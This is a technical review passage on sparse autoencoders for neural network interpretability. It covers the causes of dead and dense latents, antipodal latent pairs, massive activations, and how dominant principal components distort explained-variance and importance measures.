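Simon and colleagues chose a middle layer to represent each model, and centering failed on the one from the DNA model Evo1. Centering lowered the dead fraction at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. In this layer, 4 of the 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by how much variance they account for) held 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those few directions have much larger values than the rest, so the same small group is selected on nearly every input.

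Simon and colleagues tested this explanation by gradually evening out the variance of Evo1's activations. They replaced each component's variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the centered data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ gives every component equal variance (whitening). The dead fraction fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and reached zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$.

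Effective rank is a common measure of this concentration. If $p_j$ is component $j$'s share of the total, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j)$. It equals the number of dimensions when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one component dominates. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions, but their own results show that this is a rough guide. After centering, 21% of latents were dead in a layer of ESM3 whose effective rank was 1.4% of the number of dimensions, but only 2% were dead in a layer of the vision model DINOv2-L at 1.3%.

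Low rank also appears in ordinary language models, in the outputs of the attention sublayers, which move information between token positions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of these outputs at about 60% of the number of dimensions, across several model families. The figure was about 90% for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In a set of published SAEs for Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B, layers with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

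These percentages are not comparable with Simon and colleagues' 2%, because Wang and colleagues compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances. For two components with variances of 99 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 using singular values and 1.06 using variances.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialization, leaves the activations as they are and changes the dictionary's starting weights. It works as follows:

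1. Find the directions in which the centered activations vary most, typically 768 out of 4,096.
2. Draw random decoder directions and project them onto the space spanned by those 768.
3. Use the result as the starting encoder directions as well.

With 32,768 latents and 50 active per token, this reduced the number of dead latents on one layer's attention outputs from about 16,100 to 4. Starting in a random subspace of the same size made things worse, so the choice of directions matters.

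With a million latents, active subspace initialization and a switch from the standard optimizer, Adam, to SparseAdam together cut the dead fraction from 87% to below 1%. The initialization alone still left many latents dead at that size. SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and its running average of past gradients only when the latent has a gradient. With Adam, that average goes stale while a latent is inactive and can cause a harmful update when the latent fires again. The drop in the dead fraction therefore doesn't measure how many deaths low rank had caused.

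Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how low rank leads to dead latents. They also start both biases at zero and report no measure of the offset, which could account for some of the dead latents. Effective rank alone does not determine the dead fraction. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, but with 65,536 latents and 32 active per token, 61% were dead at layer 15 and 1.4% at layer 23.

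The two remedies suit different degrees of concentration. The attention outputs that Wang and colleagues studied had effective ranks of roughly 1,000 to 2,400, while Simon and colleagues found effective ranks of 3 to 31 in the layers where centering left many latents dead. On Evo1, active subspace initialization prevented deaths only when it kept one or two directions, which starts every latent of a large dictionary on a single line or plane.

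Whitening works at any rank, but it changes what the dictionary learns. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK dictionaries, whitening lowered average explained variance from 84% to 79% and raised the average accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent from 75% to 81%.

### The case for overlapping directions

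Dead latents could also come from dictionary directions that overlap. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the problem that an SAE with an L1 penalty tries to solve. For a fixed dictionary $D$, the ideal code for an activation $x$ is the vector $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dh \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

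If two directions in $D$ are nearly the same, either can reconstruct an activation that lies along them. A tiny change in $x$ can then switch the best code from one to the other. An encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot reproduce such jumps. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training then pushes the affected latents below zero, where they get no gradient, and call this feature starvation.

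Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), adds a penalty $\lambda_2 \lVert h \rVert^2$ and gives each latent its own L1 weight. They prove that, with those weights fixed, the ideal code moves at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as far as the activation does. On Llama they use $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, which makes the limit about 35.

To test the idea, they generated artificial activations from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. Each direction mixed a random vector with a shared vector, and a parameter $\rho$ set how much the directions overlapped. At $\rho = 0$, every method left few latents dead. The table compares TopK with the AEN-SAE at $\rho = 0.9$ and on two language models. None of the dictionaries used AuxK or any other method of reviving dead latents.

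| Activations | L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, $\rho = 0.9$ | about 16 | 98% | 41% | 47% | 51% |
| Pythia 70M | about 16 | 2% | 7% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 14% | 1% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88% | 55% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80% | 39% | 66% | 47% |

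In the artificial data, increasing the overlap between directions also increases the offset. Each activation is a sum of 16 directions with positive coefficients averaging 2, so every activation contains the common vector. At $\rho = 0.9$, the mean has a length of about $16 \times 2 \times \sqrt{0.9} \approx 30$, while the variation around it has a standard deviation of about 3.4. The severity, which is the ratio of the two, is therefore roughly 9, compared with about 0.1 at $\rho = 0$. The SAE's decoder bias starts at zero, so nothing removes the offset at the start of training.

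For a dictionary of 1,024 latents with $k = 16$, Simon and colleagues' formulas then predict that about 95% of latents are dead under TopK before training, and about 32% under ReLU. Chaudhry and colleagues found 98% dead after training for TopK, and 41% for the AEN-SAE, which uses a ReLU. The formulas are only approximate here and describe the start of training, but an offset alone could still explain most of the gap between the two designs. Repeating the experiment with centered activations would show how much of the gap overlap could explain.

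The language-model results only partly fit the overlap account. On Pythia, the AEN-SAE had more dead latents than TopK at the lower L0. On Llama, some of the live TopK directions were almost identical, but the deaths could have caused this, because under a large offset the latents most aligned with the mean survive and all learn to reconstruct it. The theory also concerns the L1 problem, whereas TopK, which has the highest dead fractions, has no L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents on Pythia to stronger penalties on highly active ones, but in their formula a latent's L1 weight falls as its average activity rises.

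The accounts conflict most directly over what centering should do. It should leave few dead latents if the offset is the cause, but make little difference if overlap is. Centering prevented nearly all the offset-related deaths in the layers Simon and colleagues tested, so overlap is unlikely to be the main cause there. Overlap could still matter where latents die during training despite a centered start. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chaudhry and colleagues report the severity of the Llama activations they used, so the cause of the deaths on that model is still unknown.

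### What the dead fraction shows about the network

A high dead fraction is a reason to check the activations for an offset or low rank. Computing severity and effective rank takes only a batch of activations, and retraining with the bias initialized at the geometric median tests whether an offset was responsible. The dead fraction alone cannot establish either cause. On one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, Simon and colleagues began with centered activations and no dead latents, yet a strong L1 penalty left about 80% dead.

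The dictionary's settings can affect the fraction of dead latents more than the activation geometry does. For the attention outputs of layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found 15% of latents dead with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 128, and 87% dead with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32, although the activations and their effective rank were the same. At matched settings, attention outputs always had more dead latents than the residual stream of the same layer, so comparing layers can be informative if the settings are identical.

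A low dead fraction does not rule out unusual geometry either. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centered JumpReLU dictionaries had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active per input, ten times the target.

A high dead fraction does not show that the network represents few concepts, even when it comes from an offset or low rank. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 annotated protein properties had at least one latent that could detect them accurately in layer 24 of ESM3. With 8,192 latents, the uncentered dictionary detected 73 properties and the centered one detected 127. A centered dictionary with 2,048 latents detected 100. The network was the same in each case, so the extra properties that the centered dictionaries detected were already in its activations.

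A lower dead fraction also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. When Simon and colleagues normalized each activation vector instead of centering it, the dead fraction on ESM3 fell from about 75% to 20%, but the dictionary detected fewer properties than the one trained with no remedy for dead latents. On Llama 3.1 8B at an L0 of about 32, Chaudhry and colleagues' AEN-SAE had nearly four times as many live latents as TopK but explained less than half as much variance.

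The 127 properties are not a count of ESM3's concepts either. Simon and colleagues chose the 187 tested properties from a list of 833 because latents had already detected them at least moderately well in ESM2, a related protein model. The test therefore leaves out properties that earlier dictionaries missed and any that biologists have not annotated.

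## Whether dense latents are signals in the network or training artifacts

Dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and sometimes on nearly half. There are few of them, but they account for much of the activity.

Many researchers suspected that dense latents were training artifacts, because sparse training is meant to make latents fire rarely, as features in superposition are supposed to do. Dense latents are also hard to explain. Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting passages on which it fires and looking for what they share, but the passages may share very little if the latent fires on every third word. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem in a protein model, where almost no latent in a high-frequency band was clearly interpretable.

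The suspicion that dense latents are training artifacts combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that no signal in the activations is active as often as these latents, so training must have produced the density. The second is that individual dense latents match nothing the network represents, even if the activations contain dense signals.

### The case for an artifact

Gao and colleagues found settings in which training does favour dense latents. A dictionary that may use $k$ latents per token can learn the $k$ directions of greatest variance and use all of them on every token, much as principal component analysis would. At $k = 32$ this solution would ignore most of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, but as $k$ approaches 768 it can compete with a sparse one. To check for this, Gao and colleagues measured the average density of the 768 densest latents in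 each dictionary. Many dense latents appeared from about $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$. Compared with smaller $k$, at $k = 512$ the reconstruction error depended much less on the dictionary's width, removing a single latent affected more output tokens, and the latents looked noticeably harder to interpret.

Some of this density follows directly from the choice of $k$ and $n$. The average density is $k/n$, so with $k = 512$ and $n = 2{,}048$ the average latent must fire on 25% of tokens, whatever GPT-2 represents. Comparing L0 with the number of dimensions is therefore a useful first check when a dictionary has hundreds of dense latents. In the invented report, L0 is a sixteenth of the number of dimensions, whereas Gao and colleagues' dense solutions began at about a third.

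Dense latents also appear at much lower L0. In research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that training can keep them because the penalty in a JumpReLU dictionary depends only on the sum of the latents' densities, $\sum_i p_i$. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as a hundred latents that each fire on 0.5%. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than the hundred rare ones would, training keeps it. The same argument applies to TopK, which fixes only the sum of the densities.

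To discourage dense latents, they added a term that grows with the square of the density:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right).$$

The constant $p_0$ is the density at which the two terms are equal. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of $3.0\lambda$, and the hundred rare ones together incur $0.525\lambda$. Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. The new penalty removed most of the dense latents and left the rest of the density histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK.

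They also changed how they scored interpretability. In the standard procedure, a language model writes an explanation of a latent from sample passages and then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The latent's score $s_i$ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, and researchers usually average it over latents with equal weight. Smith and colleagues weight each latent by its density instead:

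$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The weighted score describes the latents a reader would meet on a typical token. If the 41 dense latents in the invented report each fire on 30% of tokens, they account for 19% of the weight in the weighted average but only 0.3% in the plain average over live latents.

The plain average did not clearly differ between designs. The weighted average tended to be better with the new penalty than with the standard one, although the Gated SAE did best at low L0. In both kinds of JumpReLU dictionary, latents that fired more often tended to score lower.

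These results show that a dictionary can do without most dense latents with only slightly worse reconstruction, but they don't show that those latents are artifacts. Smith and colleagues say that the latents they removed may represent meaningful directions that nobody has learned to interpret. The penalty may also have split each dense latent into several latents that fire less often but are just as hard to interpret, and they did not test for this. The choice of penalty probably matters too. Rajamanoharan, who helped design JumpReLU SAEs, guessed in an online comment that an L1 penalty would get rid of the dense latents, but had not checked.

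### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

If training produced dense latents whatever the activations contained, a new dictionary would develop new ones even after the researcher had deleted everything the old ones reconstructed. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, ran this test on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer:

1. Train a TopK dictionary on a billion tokens of web text, and find the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.
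2. Find the subspace that these latents span, and delete each activation vector's component in it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, $x$ becomes $x - UU^\top x$.
3. Train a new dictionary on the remaining activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense, as a comparison.

With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the dictionary trained without the dense subspace had almost no dense latents, while the comparison dictionary had far more. This rules out the simplest version of the artifact account, because the dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, and training does not create new ones when those directions are removed.

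The experiment gives less evidence about why those directions are active so often. The comparison removed the same number of latents, but not necessarily the same amount of variance, and latents that fire on a third of all tokens probably account for much more variance than rare ones. A few directions with very high variance could produce dense latents whether or not the network uses them, and the result would be the same. The result therefore establishes a property of the activation geometry, but doesn't show that the network learned to compute with those directions.

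Sun and colleagues also report that the number of dense latents stays constant after about 100,000 training steps, so longer training would not remove them. We can't conclude from this whether they are signals or artifacts, because a bias toward dense latents in the loss function would also persist throughout training.

The last layer is also an unusual place for the retraining test. In Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2, the fraction of dense latents is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers and found three groups of similar subspaces: layers 0–4, layers 10–22, and the last few. Random sets of ordinary latents from different layers were nearly perpendicular. Because each layer's dictionary was trained separately, the agreement within a group is further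 evidence that the subspace comes from the activations. But it doesn't show that the retraining result would hold in the middle layers, where the dense subspace is different.

### One signed line, two latents

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs among the ten densest latents of their GPT-2 dictionaries. To measure how common they are, Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

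$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i, w^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\, \cos\!\big(w^{\text{dec}}_i, w^{\text{dec}}_j\big),$$

where $w^{\text{enc}}_i$ and $w^{\text{dec}}_i$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions. If another latent has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked that scores near 1 came only from opposites. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

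The pairing follows from a rule that most SAE designs share, namely that a latent's value cannot be negative. Suppose the activations vary along a unit direction $u$, and let $a$ be the position along it, measured from the dictionary's bias. A single latent can write $a\,u$ only when $a$ is positive. Two latents can cover the whole line:

$$a\,u = \max(a, 0)\,u + \max(-a, 0)\,(-u).$$

At most one of the two terms is nonzero on any token. If $a$ is positive about as often as it is negative, each latent fires on up to half of all tokens.

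Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that for data on a single line this is the best solution to the L1 problem with an ideal encoder. A third latent never helps, even when some values form a distant cluster. When the penalty weight is small enough for nearly perfect reconstruction, the median determines whether two latents are needed. The L1 penalty for writing the values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from a bias $b$ is $\sum_t |x_t - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, so all other values lie on one side of it and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are values on both sides and the dictionary needs an opposite pair.

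A variable active on 40% of tokens and zero otherwise therefore gets one dense latent, while one active on 60% gets two. Neither latent in a pair can fire on more than half of all tokens, which Dorrell notes matches the densities Sun and colleagues observed. The proof doesn't strictly cover their dictionaries, which use TopK and JumpReLU instead of an L1 penalty, but the identity above holds for any code without negative values. The identity also means the point where one latent stops firing and the other starts depends on the dictionary's bias, and may not be a boundary that matters to the network.

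If this account is right, the pairs should disappear once latents can take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes such a design, which keeps the $k$ values with the largest absolute size. According to Dorrell, dictionaries of this kind have no opposite pairs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another signed design, also to avoid using two latents for every two-sided direction. The variation along the line is therefore in the activations, but the method splits it into two latents. If 40 of the 41 dense latents in the invented report formed pairs, the 41 would describe 21 directions.

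Gao and colleagues had conjectured instead that the pairs were a failure of optimisation, in which one latent fires when it should not and its opposite cancels the error. Cancellation would require both latents to fire on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together, which is evidence against cancellation in the dictionaries it covers.

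Opposite directions can also belong to two separate features, as in the small network described earlier, which stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports another example, from a toy network whose true features are known. Two of those features have directions with a cosine of −0.9998. One latent in a dictionary trained on the network matched both directions almost perfectly apart from the sign, but it fired on every sample of one feature and on no sample of the other.

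This explanation is unlikely for dense pairs if the features are independent, because two features that were each active on 35% of tokens would both be active, and interfere, on 12% of tokens. But mutually exclusive features are never active together. In layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent of a pair fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". The pair could be described as a single signed variable or as two mutually exclusive features, and its geometry fits either description.

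### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, to find out what information the dense directions carry. The table shows the test for each class and whether they also intervened on the network.

| Class | Test for membership | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder direction's norm lies in the ten directions with the least effect on token scores | Ablation, for some members |
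| Context-binding | Over 75% of the changes under steering go the intended way | Steering |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | None |
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | None |
| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | None |
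| PCA | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component (PC1) | None |

The best causal evidence concerns the nullspace class. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect these scores, although they account for a large part of the vector's length. At layer 25, 0.4% of latents pass the nullspace test. Three quarters of those are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

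A direction in the unembedding's nullspace can still affect the prediction through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size just before the unembedding. A large component in the nullspace makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks everything else and the token scores move closer together. With two candidate tokens, reducing the score gap from 2 to 1 lowers the favourite's probability from 88% to 73%. The network can therefore use such a component to raise the entropy of its predictions, making them less certain.

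Sun and colleagues tested whether the network uses nullspace-aligned latents by ablating them on 10,000 tokens. For each latent with over 30% of its norm in the nullspace (taking one latent from each pair), they held the residual stream's component along the decoder direction constant, so that it no longer carried information. They compared the resulting change in entropy with the change from ablating 50 random latents. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the random ones. The largest effect came from ablating the direction shared by latents 13748 and 14325, which lowered the entropy. When they repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scale frozen at its original value, most of the effect disappeared, as expected if the direction affects entropy through the scale. This is good evidence that the network uses that one direction. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect,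 so alignment with the nullspace does not establish that a latent has a function.

The evidence for context-binding latents comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. These latents occur in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text, but what they respond to changes with the document. A pair from layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works like a register that records which of the current topics is active.

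To test this, they gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and noted the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. The model then wrote three continuations, one without steering and one steered towards each latent at twice its earlier strength. Another language model judged which set of phrases each continuation resembled. When steering changed the verdict, the change was towards the chosen latent 76.5% of the time for one layer 12 pair and 81.5% for a layer 13 pair, compared with about half if steering had no effect. Pairs needed at least 40 changes to be included. If the changes were independent, a pair with 40 would reach 75% by chance only about once in a thousand times.

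For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear using phrases from the same text and 53–80% using phrases from other texts. This fits the idea that these latents take their meaning from the context. But as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a latent's direction could also represent something fixed and very abstract that nobody has managed to describe. Steering at twice the natural strength shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally relies on it.

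The argument for the alphabet latents is different and rests on their decoder directions, which raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with the same letter. For one latent that fires on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens start with R. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so the weights show which scores the direction changes, but not how much the change matters to actual predictions. The property isn't limited to dense latents, since only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents at layer 25 are dense.

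The evidence for the other three classes is correlational. For the position latents, Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream's value along each decoder direction with the distance from text boundaries, in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They also added extra newlines to the input, and one latent that tracks paragraphs did not respond, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks. Gao and colleagues found some independent support in GPT-2. In all the dictionaries they examined, the densest latent, active on about 40% of tokens, fired more as the text went on, and the second densest, active on about 35%, fired more towards the beginning. These could be the two halves of one signed position variable. Position information would plausibly be useful to a language model on every token, but neither group removed the direction to see how that affected the model.

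The meaningful-word latents are common in early layers. Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether these latents fire, with an AUC of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on tokens where the latent fires and its accuracy on tokens where the latent is silent, so guessing scores 0.5. Sun and colleagues chose this broad category after narrower ones had predicted most latents poorly, which makes the result weaker evidence than if they had fixed the category in advance.

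The PCA class is defined by variance alone. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another 2025 workshop abstract, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. But in Gemma Scope, Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair reconstructs most of PC1, while the other dense latents have only a small part of their norm in the top five components. So the Gemma Scope dictionaries have not simply learned the principal components, as Gao and colleagues' dictionaries may have done at $k = 512$. The PC1 pair persists when L0 or the width changes, but there is no evidence of what it does.

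Together the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and they used a fixed order of priority to classify latents that pass two tests. They suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features rather than dense features. The title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is therefore stronger than the evidence supports for a dense latent picked at random, because its function is probably unknown.

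### A stable subspace with unstable latents

Even a latent that passes one of these tests may not correspond to a single variable in the network. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace is therefore a reproducible property of the activations, but how a dictionary divides it into latents depends partly on the seed.

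Sparsity normally determines how a dictionary divides a subspace into latents, but it does little to favour one division over another when the signals are dense. Suppose two variables $a$ and $b$ have perpendicular directions. A dictionary could represent them separately or as the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which carry the same information. If only one variable is nonzero on any given token, the separate version needs one active latent and the mixed version needs two, so training favours the separate one. If both are nonzero on almost every token, both versions need two active latents, so the number of active latents gives no reason to prefer either.

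Sun and colleagues raise the same concern about their position latents. Latents that correlate with the distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with the distance from the last newline, partly because the two distances are correlated in text. But a latent could also be a mixture of a sentence variable and a paragraph variable. Some dense latents may be more stable than others. The two densest latents in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries kept the same description across dictionary widths, although latents with similar descriptions can have different directions.

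The number of latents near the 10% cut-off is also unreliable. In the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of latents above 5% or 10% density jumps at some layers, but the fractions above 20% and 30% do not. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps to variation in SAE training rather than differences between the layers. A stricter cut-off of 20% also made the grouping of dense subspaces across layers clearer.

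To test whether the network depends on a dense signal, a researcher should ablate whole lines or the whole dense subspace. Zeroing one latent of an opposite pair removes only half of a signed variable, or a bit of each variable if the dictionary has mixed several.

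## What explained variance hides

In Gemma Scope, one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of PC1, the direction of greatest variance. Such a direction can also decide the reconstruction score, because FVU weights every direction by its variance. Take any set of perpendicular directions that covers the whole space. If $w_j$ is the share of the total variance along direction $j$, and $\text{FVU}_j$ is the fraction of that variance left unexplained, then

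$$\text{FVU} = \sum_j w_j\,\text{FVU}_j.$$

Suppose one of 1,000 directions holds 97% of the variance. A dictionary that reproduces that direction perfectly and returns the mean for the other 999 has an explained variance of 97%.

### Massive activations

Variance this uneven is common in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few activations that can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in two fixed dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. They barely change with the input, act as essential bias terms, and draw attention from later tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one MLP sublayer, which produces them when a single channel of its input is extreme enough.

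Subtracting the mean removes an offset that all tokens share, but not a huge value that only a few tokens have. Suppose ordinary activations lie at a typical distance of 1 from their mean, and 1.4% of tokens are displaced by 47 in one direction. The displacement adds a variance of $0.014 \times 0.986 \times 47^2 \approx 30.5$, which is 97% of the total.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Wikipedia text through ten language models and found that the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share is 10% after the first layer and 93% after the fourth, and it drops to 6% after the final normalization. In three untrained versions of the model, it is about 4–5% at every layer, so PC1's dominance comes from training.

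The network depends on PC1, but in some models it needs only the average value for each token position. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value in GPT-2 with the overall average, the prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they used the average for the token's position instead, it stayed at 3.93. Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way. In these two models, a dictionary that reconstructs PC1 well has captured something the network depends on, but very little about what the text says. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

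### Splitting the error along PC1

The reconstruction error has one part along PC1 and one part perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}.$$

Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries with $k = 64$ and four latents per dimension. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of their total error, so the first term almost vanishes:

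$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}.$$

For GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 96.85% of the variance and the total FVU is 0.443%. The formula gives $0.00443 / 0.0315 \approx 14.1\%$, which matches the measured value. Rounding the inputs to 97% and 0.4% would give 13%, so the PC1 share must be given to several digits when it is close to 100%.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
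|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

Qwen's dictionary explains the largest share of total variance (99.96%) but the smallest share of the variance outside PC1. Total explained variance is no more reliable for comparing layers of one model. If dictionaries for the first and fifth layers of Pythia-160M both reconstructed PC1 perfectly and left 15% of the other variance unexplained, their total explained variances would be about 86% and 99%.

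Dictionaries trained on the same activations share the same $w_1$, so total FVU ranks them correctly as long as they all reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. But cutting GPT-2's error outside PC1 from 14% to 12% would lower total FVU by only 0.06 percentage points. Even the FVU outside PC1 measures only the size of the remaining error, not whether it comes from features the dictionary missed or from noise in the activations.

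### Why each run rebuilds PC1 differently

The TopK loss depends only on the reconstruction, so training has no reason to prefer one exact reconstruction of PC1 over another. Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1, $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it, and $\theta$ an angle below 90 degrees. Two latents can have the decoder directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

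If both take the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. This works for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$, and GPT-2's activations have 767 dimensions perpendicular to PC1, so two training runs are unlikely to learn the same pair. Delisle and Tan prove that a signal along one direction has infinitely many exact TopK solutions, and that the active decoder directions in one solution can be almost perpendicular to those in another.

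The trained dictionaries fit this account. Delisle and Tan measured each latent's alignment with PC1 as its squared cosine with that direction. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 latents with intermediate alignment, which they call tiles. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a match (a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) in a dictionary trained from another seed. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 had matches at the dictionary's normal overall rate. Half of the dictionaries also contained one or two latents that pointed nearly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

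The number of tiles depends on the training settings. GPT-2 dictionaries had a median of 65 tiles at $k = 64$ and 35 at $k = 32$, while doubling the width barely changed the number, to 64. On GPT-2 tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least 0.01, compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens. Latents that share PC1 are therefore not separate features.

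### The effect on importance rankings

Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents by this measure were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones, the opposite of what one would expect. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results.

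Tiles rank so high because they cancel each other's sideways parts. At $\theta = 80°$, each latent in the pair has an alignment of 0.03. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but removing only one leaves about $8.3a^2$, nearly all of it along $u$, because the other latent's sideways part is no longer cancelled. To check this in real dictionaries, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This produced 97.5% of the loss increase from removing the whole latent in GPT-2 and 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest share among nine models. Much of a tile's importance therefore comes from its role in a cancellation that the dictionary created.

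The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with positive values it takes elsewhere, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents had a match. On Pythia-1.4B the figure was still only 27.5%. Leaving the first token of each text out of the loss raised GPT-2's matched share from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

### A magnitude penalty and a bypass

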